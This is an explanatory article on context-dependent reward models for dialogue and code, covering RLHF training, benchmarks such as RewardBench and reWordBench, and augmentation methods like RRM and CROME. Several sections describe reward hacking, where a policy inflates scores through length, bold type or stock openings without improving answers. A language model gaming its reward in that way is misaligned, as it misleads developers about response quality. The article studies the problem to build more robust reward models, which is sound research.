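# Reward models that depend on context in dialogue and code

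## What a reward model reads and what robustness means

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and coding assistants, with an algorithm that makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Formally, the score depends on both the response and its context, which is everything else the reward model receives: the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, standing instructions, documents or code. Yet researchers have found well-regarded reward models whose judgements hardly change when someone replaces the request with another. Work on context-dependent reward models aims to fix this in conversation and software development.

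### From preferences to a trained model

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), RLHF first became popular for simulated walking and Atari games, where people compared examples of behaviour, so nobody had to write a formula for good performance. OpenAI later used it to train its GPT-3 models to follow instructions, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

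The process usually starts from a language model trained to imitate good answers. Annotators see a prompt x with two responses and mark the better one. The prompt, the two responses and this label form a preference pair. The annotators can be people or, more cheaply, other language models.

Next comes the reward model, r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number. Engineers often build it from a copy of a language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single value. To connect scores with preferences they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If y₁ is the response that the annotators preferred and y₂ the other one, then

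P(y₁ beats y₂, given x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

and training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss

loss = log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap. When the gap is 0, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. When the gap is 3, the loss is 0.05 if the preferred response has the higher score and 3.05 if it has the lower one. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the loss, even if that number differs from prompt to prompt.

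In the last step the language model, which the field calls the policy, learns to produce responses that score highly. The usual objective, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write it in *RRM*, is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, reference model).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has drifted from that of a reference model, normally the policy before this step, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a simpler successor, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops one of PPO's auxiliary networks and instead compares responses within a group.

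Developers can also use the scores without training the policy. In best-of-K, they sample K responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimisation exploits its flaws. Reward hacking means raising the score through features that the reward model scores highly but that do not improve the response. Length is the best-known example. Liu and colleagues also list bold type, emojis and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:". They point out that a reward model can easily learn to favour such features, since counting words already gives 80% accuracy if the longer response is preferred in 80% of the pairs.

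*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes classifiers that output a single number from generative reward models, which are language models that give their verdict as text, and from implicit rewards, which developers compute from the policy's own probabilities. The Bradley-Terry classifier, which is of the first kind, best illustrates how a reward model can come to ignore its context.

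### How the loss can fall while the prompt goes unread

Suppose a reward model has learned one fixed score for each response, regardless of the prompt. The first two rows below are the two pairs in its training set, and the third is a request that arrives later.

| Prompt | Better response (score) | Worse response (score) | Reward gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a dinner for a vegetarian guest | Mushroom risotto (1.5) | Roast chicken (−1.5) | 3 | 0.05 |
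| Suggest a drink to help me sleep | Camomile tea (1.5) | Espresso (−1.5) | 3 | 0.05 |
| Suggest a drink to keep me awake | Espresso (−1.5) | Camomile tea (1.5) | −3 | 3.05 |

Training reduced the average loss on the two training pairs from 0.69, with all scores at zero, to 0.05. A reward model whose scores depended correctly on both requests could have produced exactly the same numbers. The difference shows only in the third row, where the response-only model assigns 95% probability to the wrong drink.

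If the training set had included the third row, the shortcut would have failed. When the reward gap between tea and espresso is fixed at g, the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)) under one prompt and log(1 + exp(g)) under the other. Their sum is lowest at g = 0, where the loss on each pair is again 0.69, so only a model that uses the prompt can get both pairs right. But such data are rare. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the number of possible responses, which is so much larger than any dataset that the same two responses almost never appear under another prompt. The model can then fit each pair separately, using any feature that distinguishes its two responses.

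The way annotators compare responses makes this worse. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both are normally on topic, and anything the prompt adds equally to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary training never gives the reward model a response with a prompt from another example, which would expose a preference for the response regardless of the prompt.

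Mao and colleagues use the term "prompt-free reward" for the part of a response's score that doesn't change with the prompt. In the table, it is the entire score. Some prompt-free reward is harmless and even useful, because a false statement or a program that crashes is a poor answer to nearly any request. It also helps a reward model do well on familiar data, where the question can often be guessed from the answer. It becomes a problem when two responses are both competent and only the context determines which is better.

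### Where the context decides

In dialogue, the fact that determines which response is better may be in an earlier turn. A well-reviewed horror film is a fine suggestion for tonight unless the user mentioned, four messages ago, that a six-year-old will be watching. The fact may also be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. A complete solution to an algebra problem is better than a hint in a general chatbot, but worse in a tutoring application whose system prompt forbids giving answers away. The user's own situation can also matter. Either ibuprofen or paracetamol is reasonable advice for an ordinary headache, but the response should recommend paracetamol if the user has a stomach ulcer.

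The quality of a code change also depends on context. The issue, a written bug report or feature request, defines what a patch should achieve. If a function crashes on an empty list, one patch might return zero and another might raise a clear error, and the issue determines which is correct. A patch that looks good by itself can also be wrong for the repository, which is the project's whole body of code. Python's `match` statement is often neater than a chain of `if` tests, but it requires version 3.10 or later, so the chain is better in a project that still supports version 3.8. For coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, the context also includes their earlier actions. Deleting a temporary file is good housekeeping if the agent created it, but may destroy somebody's data if the file was there before the agent started.

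### Three levels of robustness

Papers on reward models use "robust" to mean at least three different things, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

At level 1, the score changes when relevant context changes. The usual test keeps both responses, replaces their prompt with a random one from the dataset, and compares the reward gaps before and after. If the gap doesn't change, the preference did not depend on the prompt. This test is rather crude, since the new prompt may suit neither response. A more precise test edits a single fact, such as the ulcer in the example above, so that a careful annotator would reverse the preference, and checks whether the ranking reverses too.

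At level 2, the score doesn't change when irrelevant wording changes. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* to test this, with 28 ways of altering a prompt and its responses without changing which response is better. Some are paraphrases and typing errors. Others are specific to code, such as renaming the variables and stripping the spaces from both programs, or writing the comment "# bad" after every line of both. The test uses the ranking rather than the raw scores because a change such as putting quotation marks around a response might justify a slightly lower score, but it should lower both responses' scores equally.

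In the mathematics problems that Wu and colleagues started from, correct answers always appeared in a typeset box and wrong ones under the heading "# Answer". When they swapped the two formats, the reward models' accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. On a set of hard chat comparisons, training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the average loss of accuracy under alteration from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy on the unaltered comparisons fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests a related weakness by generating stylistic variants of both responses in each comparison.

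Level 2 says little about level 1. A reward model that ignores the prompt altogether is perfectly stable when someone rewords the prompt.

Level 3 concerns the policy rather than the reward model. The policy should still answer well on new prompts and after strong optimisation against the reward. The common measure for new prompts is the win rate, the share of prompts on which people or a strong language model prefer the policy's answer to a reference model's. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic test of strong optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels for 100,000 pairs, then optimised policies against these proxies. The gold reward rose and then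 fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

For best-of-K, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. (This β has nothing to do with the price of drifting in the training objective.) The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the policy is back where it began. Best-of-K moves along the curve slowly. Its KL divergence is log K − (K − 1)/K, about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, whereas reinforcement learning travels much further. More preference data and larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. The gold reward is itself the output of a model, of course, so the experiment measures drift away from that model's taste and not from people's.

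Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, not the number of samples. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation does not help because the comparisons provide no more information. Adding data then raises the maximum gain, but slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by about 12%. The theory simplifies the role of context. It gives each response one fixed quality and lets the prompt determine only which responses are eligible, so tea and espresso could never change places as they do in the table.

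### What RewardBench measures

Most papers report results on *RewardBench*, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI. Each item has a prompt, a response that people have verified as better, and a worse response. The reward model scores both responses, and the item counts as a win if the better one gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The four main sections contain 2,985 items and cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The reasoning section includes 984 pairs of correct and buggy code in six programming languages.

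This is accuracy with the prompt held fixed, which differs from all three levels, though parts of the test come close to level 1. Many of the wrong responses in the hard chat section are polished answers to a slightly different prompt, and the highest-ranked model in the original paper scored 76.8% there, against 96.9% in ordinary chat. The safety section mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous, but a reward model that always ranked the refusal first would still get 490 of its 740 comparisons right, or 66%. The test includes little long context. The only multi-turn conversations are in a fifth section of older datasets, which counts for half as much as each of the others, and the coding items compare single solutions without a surrounding repository.

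*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. Most sections offer one right response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The results suggest that reward models detect coarse mismatches between prompt and response more reliably than subtle ones. The top model picked the on-topic answer over off-topic ones 98.4% of the time, but it was right only 66.3% of the time when the prompt contained a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter u, and three of the four responses broke it. Malik and colleagues consider a good score on such tests necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF.

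## Training on responses paired with the wrong prompt

Ordinary preference data lacks examples of answers paired with the wrong prompt, but they are easy to make. A developer takes the answer to one request, puts it under another, and labels it as bad. Three projects between 2023 and 2025 used such mismatches, at first mainly to test reward models and later to train them. The projects differ in how closely the wrong prompt resembles the right one, and the degree of resemblance limits what a reward model can learn from the mismatch.

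### Contrast Instructions

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of requests that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first request is about RAM and the second is about ROM, two kinds of computer memory. In another, one request is for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the other is for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Shen and colleagues found the pairs automatically in four existing datasets, which cover StackExchange questions, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They used a model to turn the requests into vectors and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. Requests with a higher similarity may mean the same thing.

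Call the two requests A and B, and the responses that people preferred for them a and b. The test has two metrics:

response consistency = share of items where r(A, a) > r(A, b)

instruction consistency = share of items where r(A, a) > r(B, a)

A reward model that ignored the request would score about 50% on response consistency, because whichever response it rates higher is right for only one of the two requests.

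| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| With ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuned on contrast examples | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | – |

The standard reward models, which Shen and colleagues built from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, scored barely above that 50%, although they ranked three quarters of ordinary test pairs correctly. The human figures are rough because they come from a majority vote of three of the paper's authors on 100 random items. They also suggest that nearly a fifth of the items have no clear answer, which is unsurprising because software selected the pairs.

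Instruction consistency is less reliable than response consistency because it compares scores under different prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine how those scores relate. Suppose a reward model gives responses a and b scores of 2 and −1 under request A, and 5 and 8 under request B. It ranks the responses correctly both times, but it fails on instruction consistency because a scores higher under B than under A. Shen and colleagues expected instruction consistency to be lower because the reward model isn't trained to rank instructions.

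They proposed two remedies. ConvexDA changes the training data. It makes five variants of each preference pair by replacing words in the responses with synonyms, maps their meanings in two dimensions, and replaces the original pair with one variant from the edge of the group, so the dataset stays the same size. RewardFusion works when the reward model is in use. It finds training examples whose cosine similarity to the new prompt and response is above 0.95 and averages their scores with the new one, weighted by similarity. Together the remedies added about four points to each metric. This is perhaps surprising, because neither exposes the reward model to responses paired with the wrong prompt.

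Training directly on examples in the contrast format raised response consistency to 64.2%. Shen and colleagues call that comparison unfair because the training examples have the same form as the test. Even with that advantage, most of the gap to human performance remained. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs rose by only one point, so a developer who looked only at that measure would hardly have noticed the improvement.

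Two LLaMA-7B policies were trained with PPO on StackExchange questions, one with the standard reward model and the other with the version fine-tuned on contrast examples. No policy was trained with ConvexDA or RewardFusion. Human raters judged the answers to 500 test questions on a scale where a partly useful answer counts as 50%. Average usefulness was 50.9% with the standard reward model and 57.8% with the fine-tuned one, a statistically significant difference. Relevance was 92% and factuality about 50% for both policies. On *MT-Bench*, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the fine-tuned reward model raised the policy's score from 3.44 to 3.89 on single-turn questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 on multi-turn ones.

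Both policies therefore stayed on topic, and the improvement was in how direct and useful the answers were. When asked whether "lemonade" is countable, the policy with the standard reward model said that one can't refer to a single glass of it, then recommended ordering "a lemonade" a few sentences later. The other policy explained that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade. This is evidence at level 3, but it comes from one pair of rather weak policies in one domain.

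### RRM: shuffling the whole dataset

Liu and colleagues drew their wrong prompts at random from the dataset. Their method, RRM (robust reward model), starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence which. The prompt and the two responses determine S, the contextual signal, which measures how much better one response meets the request than the other. The responses alone determine A, the artifact, which covers length, bold type, stock phrases and anything else that does not depend on the prompt. In the graph, S influences C, the preference label, and the reward model should behave as if A does not.

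Ordinary data can't always show whether that second arrow exists. Suppose the probability of a preference depends on β₁S + β₂A, and that in the training data the better response is always longer in proportion to how much better it is, so A = kS. The sum is then (β₁ + kβ₂)S. Only the combined weight affects the loss, so a reward model that relies entirely on length fits as well as one that relies entirely on the contextual signal.

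To break this link, RRM shuffles the dataset twice, which gives every example two random partners. The three examples contain six responses, which form 15 possible pairs under the first example's prompt. One of these is the original pair, so the method creates 14 new comparisons. If only one response in a new comparison belongs to the prompt, RRM labels it the winner. If neither does, RRM labels the comparison a tie, and the reward model should give each response a 50% chance of winning.

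The earlier request for a vegetarian dinner, where annotators preferred mushroom risotto to roast chicken, is paired here with a request for a drink that helps with sleep (camomile tea preferred to espresso) and a question about removing a red wine stain (salt and cold water preferred to a hot iron). The labels under the dinner request are as follows.

| Comparison | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
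| Risotto against roast chicken | 1 | Risotto wins (original) |
| Risotto against tea, espresso, salt or hot iron | 4 | Risotto wins |
| Roast chicken against tea, espresso, salt or hot iron | 4 | Roast chicken wins |
| Any two of tea, espresso, salt and hot iron | 6 | Tie |

In the third row, the roast chicken, which annotators rejected, ranks above the tea, which they preferred for a different request. Liu and colleagues assume that a losing response is still an acceptable attempt at its own prompt, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

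These comparisons are essential. If all three preferred responses are in bold and the other three are plain, bold wins every time in the original data. Nine of the 15 comparisons in the table set a bold response against a plain one. Bold wins three of these, ties four and loses two, and in both losses roast chicken beats another prompt's winner. Without those two comparisons, bold would never lose, and a reward model could still gain by favouring it.

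The assumption creates a safety problem. If annotators rejected a response because it was dangerous, the augmentation may label it as the preferred response. It may also label a safe and an unsafe response as a tie, although the safe one is preferable under almost any prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest filtering out such cases with a separate safety model, but leave this for future work.

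Liu and colleagues tested RRM on 700,000 preference pairs with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Their reward model reads both responses at once and outputs the probability that the first is better. Because many of the new comparisons would be too easy, they ran an ordinary reward model on a random half and kept those where its probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. The final dataset had 2.4 million examples. On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The hard chat section improved most, from 51.5% to 65.6%, and safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, but reasoning, which includes the code comparisons, fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. The ties plausibly also lower reasoning accuracy, since they train the reward model to treat a correct program and a broken one as equally good whenever neither fits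 the prompt.

The policies improved as well. Some were best-of-K policies, and Liu and colleagues trained others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. The reward model formed each pair by choosing the best and worst of five responses to a prompt. *AlpacaEval 2* compared each policy's answers with GPT-4's, and its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if length had no effect.

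| Policy | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 raised RRM's length-controlled win rate by 15 points and the ordinary model's by less than 4, so RRM held up better under stronger selection. But for DPO, the plain win rate rose by only two points, and most of the improvement came from much shorter answers that won about as often.

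Correcting for length alone achieves most of RRM's gain. Liu and colleagues also tested *ODIN*, an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model and does not use mismatched prompts. Its DPO policy had a length-controlled win rate of 48.3%, compared with 52.5% for RRM's, and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench (8.39 against 8.31). RRM also reduced a bias unrelated to length. When Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training responses, the ordinary reward model learned to favour that phrase, and best-of-K selection with RRM was less susceptible to it. Leaving out the ties made little difference to the policies. It lowered the length-controlled win rate by less than a point and raised the MT-Bench score.

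Other researchers have found similar benefits. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes RRM's use of comparisons with random responses as effective. The CROME team retrained RRM on a different dataset and again found large gains in hard chat. RRM lowered reasoning accuracy in only one of their six comparisons.

### CROME: edited responses and deliberate ties

RRM treats a response as either belonging to the prompt or not. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) considered this too coarse. Their method, CROME, adds comparisons between two answers to the same question that differ mainly in one aspect of quality.

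A language model lists the attributes that should determine a good answer to the question, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. If the question is how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, an accurate answer might be "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." The degraded version changes ten minutes to three and keeps everything else, so the reward model can't tell the two apart by length or style. An upgraded version of "Boil it until it's done" might be "Boil it for about ten minutes, until the yolk is firm." The method labels the original as better than a degraded version and worse than an upgraded one.

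The upgrade in this example is also longer, so on its own it would again teach the reward model to like length. CROME therefore places the same two answers under an unrelated question, say about the capital of Peru, and labels them as a tie. The extra length should now earn nothing. It does the same with pairs from the original dataset. For a tie with reward gap g, the loss is

tie loss = ½ [log(1 + exp(−g)) + log(1 + exp(g))].

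This loss rises from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 1.55 at a gap of 3. Training minimises the equally weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary preference loss. As in RRM, a filter keeps only the new comparisons that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

This design doesn't require anyone to list the artifacts in advance. The language model has to identify what makes an answer good, and the ties cover whatever else varies. But it takes several language model calls for each original pair, and the edits are never perfectly isolated.

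Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, training all three on the *UltraFeedback* preference dataset. The table shows the accuracy of pairwise reward models built from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The RewardBench columns are averages over three training runs.

| | RewardBench average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
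| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain on RewardBench of up to 5.4 points. The gain over RRM here is 5.3 points, nearly all of it from safety and reasoning. CROME has no consistent advantage in hard chat, where it beat RRM in three of six comparisons across three base models and two types of reward model, and lost the other three. With a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same Gemma 2, for instance, CROME's average was two points higher than RRM's, but its hard chat score was lower, at 65.8% compared with 69.2%.

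A language model that writes the edits might simply pass its own judgement on to the reward model. To check this, Srivastava and colleagues had the weaker Gemma 3 27B write the edits instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank to 2.6 points. The method still works with a weaker editor, but about half of the benefit seems to depend on the quality of the edits.

### What the reWordBench results add

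reWordBench measures stability at level 2, and Wu and colleagues present it as complementary to tests of sensitivity such as Contrast Instructions. In a harsher version of its comment test, every line of the correct program ends in "# bad" and every line of the wrong one in "# good". Of the seven classifiers they tested, the one with the best accuracy before alteration lost first place after 18 of the 28 alterations.

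Wu and colleagues' own remedy resembles CROME's ties, but it keeps the prompt and paraphrases the response. For a response y with a human score s and a paraphrase y′, training minimises

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

with α = 10. The second term penalises any difference between the two scores. Although the reward model saw only paraphrases, it also became more stable under quite different alterations. The policies benefited too. When a language model compared answers chosen or trained with the two reward models, those from the more stable one won up to 59% of the time against those from a standard one.

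CROME beat RRM and the ordinary reward model on 21 of the 23 alterations that Srivastava and colleagues tried. They rebuilt the benchmark because its developers had not yet released it. Much of CROME's lead existed before any alteration. Relative to its RewardBench accuracy, CROME lost 19.8% and RRM lost 21.5%, so the two differ less in stability than in accuracy. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the three reward models scored within about a point of each other, so ordinary test accuracy is again a poor way to tell them apart.

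Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of ties. In one, the language model rewrote the worse answer to match the substance of the better one while keeping its own style. These ties gave the best results on reWordBench, while ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Every variant with ties did better than training on the edited answers alone. Ties hardly mattered in RRM. They may matter more in CROME because its edits introduce new side effects that the ties need to cancel.

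The evidence on policies is limited to best-of-K selection. With 32 samples per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the answer selected by CROME in 45% of cases and the one selected by RRM in 22%, and rated the rest as ties. Selection with CROME also reduced harmful answers on a safety test without noticeably increasing refusals of harmless requests. These experiments don't show what happens when reinforcement learning heavily optimizes a policy for CROME's scores.

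### Does rejecting the wrong topic teach close reading?

Pairing prompts with random responses produces almost no hard examples for a reward model. If a prompt asks for a vegetarian dinner and the mismatched response suggests camomile tea, the model can reject the response without taking the word "vegetarian" into account, because camomile tea is a bad dinner for anyone.

A reward model could satisfy every label in the RRM example using only the prompt's topic. It could give 0 to any off-topic response, and 5 plus a fixed score to any on-topic response. If the fixed scores are 1.5 for risotto and tea and −1.5 for roast chicken and espresso, then under the dinner request the risotto gets 6.5, the chicken 3.5 and everything else 0. This scoring rule matches all 15 labels. But if the prompt asks for a drink to keep someone awake, tea and espresso are both on topic, so tea gets 6.5 and espresso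 3.5. The reward model still ranks tea first, as it did before the augmentation.

Liu and colleagues argue that training on the augmented data removes the arrow from the artifact to the label. Their argument doesn't rule out a score that checks the topic and then rewards bold type. Such a score depends on the prompt, so it would count as contextual signal in their graph. The same objection applies to CROME, because its edited answers stay paired with their original questions and its mismatched questions are unrelated. CROME's edits do at least push the fixed part of the score towards accuracy and away from style.

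There is only indirect evidence on whether real reward models learn this shortcut. RRM created 14 new comparisons for each of 700,000 pairs, or 9.8 million in total. Its filter tested half of these and kept about 1.7 million, so the ordinary reward model was already close to the label on roughly two thirds of the comparisons tested. Many of those kept were probably ties, because ordinary training doesn't teach a reward model to score two irrelevant responses equally. RewardBench 2 provides similar evidence, since its top model was far better at spotting off-topic answers than at checking precise constraints.

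RRM's 14-point gain in hard chat is the best evidence that this training teaches a reward model to check more than the broad topic. The wrong responses in hard chat often answer a slightly different prompt, so checking only the broad topic shouldn't help much. But those responses are also polished, and a reward model that had only stopped rewarding polish would improve on them too. Testing RRM and CROME on Contrast Instructions, or on prompts with a single decisive fact changed, could distinguish between the two explanations. Neither paper's main results include such a test.

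Similar prompts are a more promising source of training data than random ones, because topic alone can't separate an answer about RAM from one about ROM. Shen and colleagues reached only 64.2% with them, but their base model dates from early 2023 and a current one would probably do better. Similar prompts are also harder to find, and the more alike two requests are, the more often one answer suits both. Similarly, in code, a patch for an unrelated project is easy to reject by its file names, but choosing between two plausible patches for the same bug requires reading the issue. Other researchers have instead collected data in which a stated standard reverses the preference between two responses, or changed the training objective.

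More recent work shows which shortcuts ordinary training still produces. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets of two datasets of human conversations. For each preference pair, they compared the probability of the correct label under the models trained with that pair and the models trained without it. A large difference means the reward model memorised the pair instead of learning a rule that covers it.

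In the dataset with responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of memorisation, apart from how strongly the user preferred one response, was which models had written the two responses. The reward model had learned to favour the style of certain models and then memorised the exceptions. By contrast, it applied a general preference for longer answers to new pairs, even where a short answer was better, and memorised cases that broke the rule. It similarly favoured compliance with the request and had to memorise refusals. These findings are statistical associations from a base model with only one billion parameters, though a smaller experiment with a larger model found the same pattern.

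Mismatched prompts should help with both habits, because a response paired with somebody else's prompt loses even if it is long or in a favoured model's style. They would do less about the main shortcut in the second dataset, which came from how its developers recruited users and evidently relied on the prompt itself. The reward model did much worse on new pairs from less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a separate recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that it had memorised this trait through the users' prompts and preferences.

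*HARVE* (2026) removes shortcuts another way, without further training. It uses a small set of good and reward-hacked responses to find directions in the reward model's internal representation that are associated with hacking, then removes them from the final scoring layer. All eight reward models tested on its benchmark of 1,203 pairs of good and reward-hacked responses failed severely in particular categories. Editing the scoring layer can make it less sensitive to a bad feature, but can't supply information missing from the context. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward model did only moderately well on a group of pairs about politically charged topics, even after training on them. The better response depended on the user's own views, which were missing from the context and can't be recovered by shuffling prompts.

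## Multi-turn dialogue: making the reward depend on earlier turns

Training on mismatched prompts teaches a reward model to reject responses that answer a different question. In a conversation, however, a bad response often does answer the latest message but conflicts with something the user said several turns earlier. For example, a horror film is a bad recommendation if the user said earlier that a six-year-old would be watching. A reward model that read only the last message could reject every mismatched response and still give that recommendation a high score.

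### Deleting the start of the conversation

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model uses the conversation before a response. They trained an ordinary reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 161,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out pairs, they then deleted more and more of the conversation, starting from the beginning, and checked how often the preferred response still scored higher.

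| Context removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The reward model that Dou and colleagues studied does use its context, but it relies mainly on the last few lines. Removing the first 90% of the context lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing the next 7% lowered it by another 6.6. The oldest text was removed first, so the last text left was the end of the user's latest message. With only 3% of the context left, the model was still 12 points better than guessing, and most of that is probably prompt-free reward. Dou and colleagues draw a somewhat different conclusion, that the model learned a shortcut in training and now judges mostly by the response.

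Whether this is a fault depends on how often the early turns matter. Dou and colleagues took the conversations with more than 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), cut each into ten equal segments, and asked GPT-4o whether each segment was relevant to judging the two responses. Relevant segments appeared throughout the conversations but clustered at the end. Dou and colleagues treat this clustering as a cause of the shortcut, since training rarely penalises a reward model for ignoring the beginning. But the clustering also weakens the deletion experiment, because even a perfect judge would lose little accuracy if the text deleted first matters least. Repeating the test on only those pairs whose relevant segments come early would show whether reward models ignore early turns that matter. GPT-4o's labels would make that possible, but the paper gives only the overall curve.

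### Editing what the user said

A more direct test is to keep the response fixed and change the conversation so that the response no longer fits. Dou and colleagues did this by hand and published two examples.

In one example, a user planning a plant-based diet asks for tips on switching. The reward model gave 3.06 to a response that recommends preparing meals in advance, trying new recipes and eating a variety of whole foods. In the edited version, the user is switching for ethical and environmental reasons, and the last message asks for other ways to reduce their environmental impact. The same response mostly doesn't answer that question, but its score fell only slightly, to 2.91.

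The other example isolates the effect of an earlier turn. A user says early on that they need a laptop for work and browsing, and finally asks for a few models suitable for everyday office work. The response lists three gaming laptops, and the reward model gave it a score of 1.52. The edit shortens the last message to a request for a few more laptops and leaves the earlier turns unchanged. Gaming laptops are still just as unsuitable, but the score rose to 2.36. The reward model seems to have penalized the mistake only when the last message repeated the requirement.

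Two hand-picked cases can't show how common this is. They also compare scores under different prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine how those scores relate. A third test avoids both problems by comparing rankings across a whole test set. In the *RPR* dataset, each question comes with two scenarios, and the response that is better under one is worse under the other. The reward model correctly reversed its ranking in 19% of cases and kept the same favourite in the rest. However, the scenarios are explicit descriptions rather than remarks in an earlier turn, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the failure.

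### What attention measurements can show

Dou and colleagues also examined the internal workings of the reward model. It is a transformer, a network that processes text in layers, and it computes the score from its internal state at the last token. In each layer, attention weights determine how much that token draws from each earlier token, and the weights add up to 100%.

Averaged over groups of four layers, 60% to 89% of the attention went to two special tokens, one marking the start of the text and the other the end of the context. The whole context received 5% to 22%, which the paper describes as insufficient. But the response received only 6% to 20%, and less than the context in most groups of layers. These measurements alone therefore don't show that the response dominates the score.

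A more basic objection is that attention need not show what a model uses. The end-of-context marker comes after the whole conversation, so in the lower layers it can collect information from every turn. When the last token attends to the marker in a higher layer, it may be getting information from the conversation indirectly. Response tokens can carry information from the context in the same way.

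Researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions before reward models were common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. One network classed a film review as negative while attending mostly to the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Across their datasets, the weights correlated only weakly with how much the prediction depended on each word. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found that such alternative weights do badly on a simple diagnostic test, and concluded that the earlier work had not ruled out attention as an explanation. Neither paper's main experiments involve transformers,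 but the dispute is a reason to trust the deletions and edits more than the attention measurements, because deletions and edits show how the score changes when the input changes.

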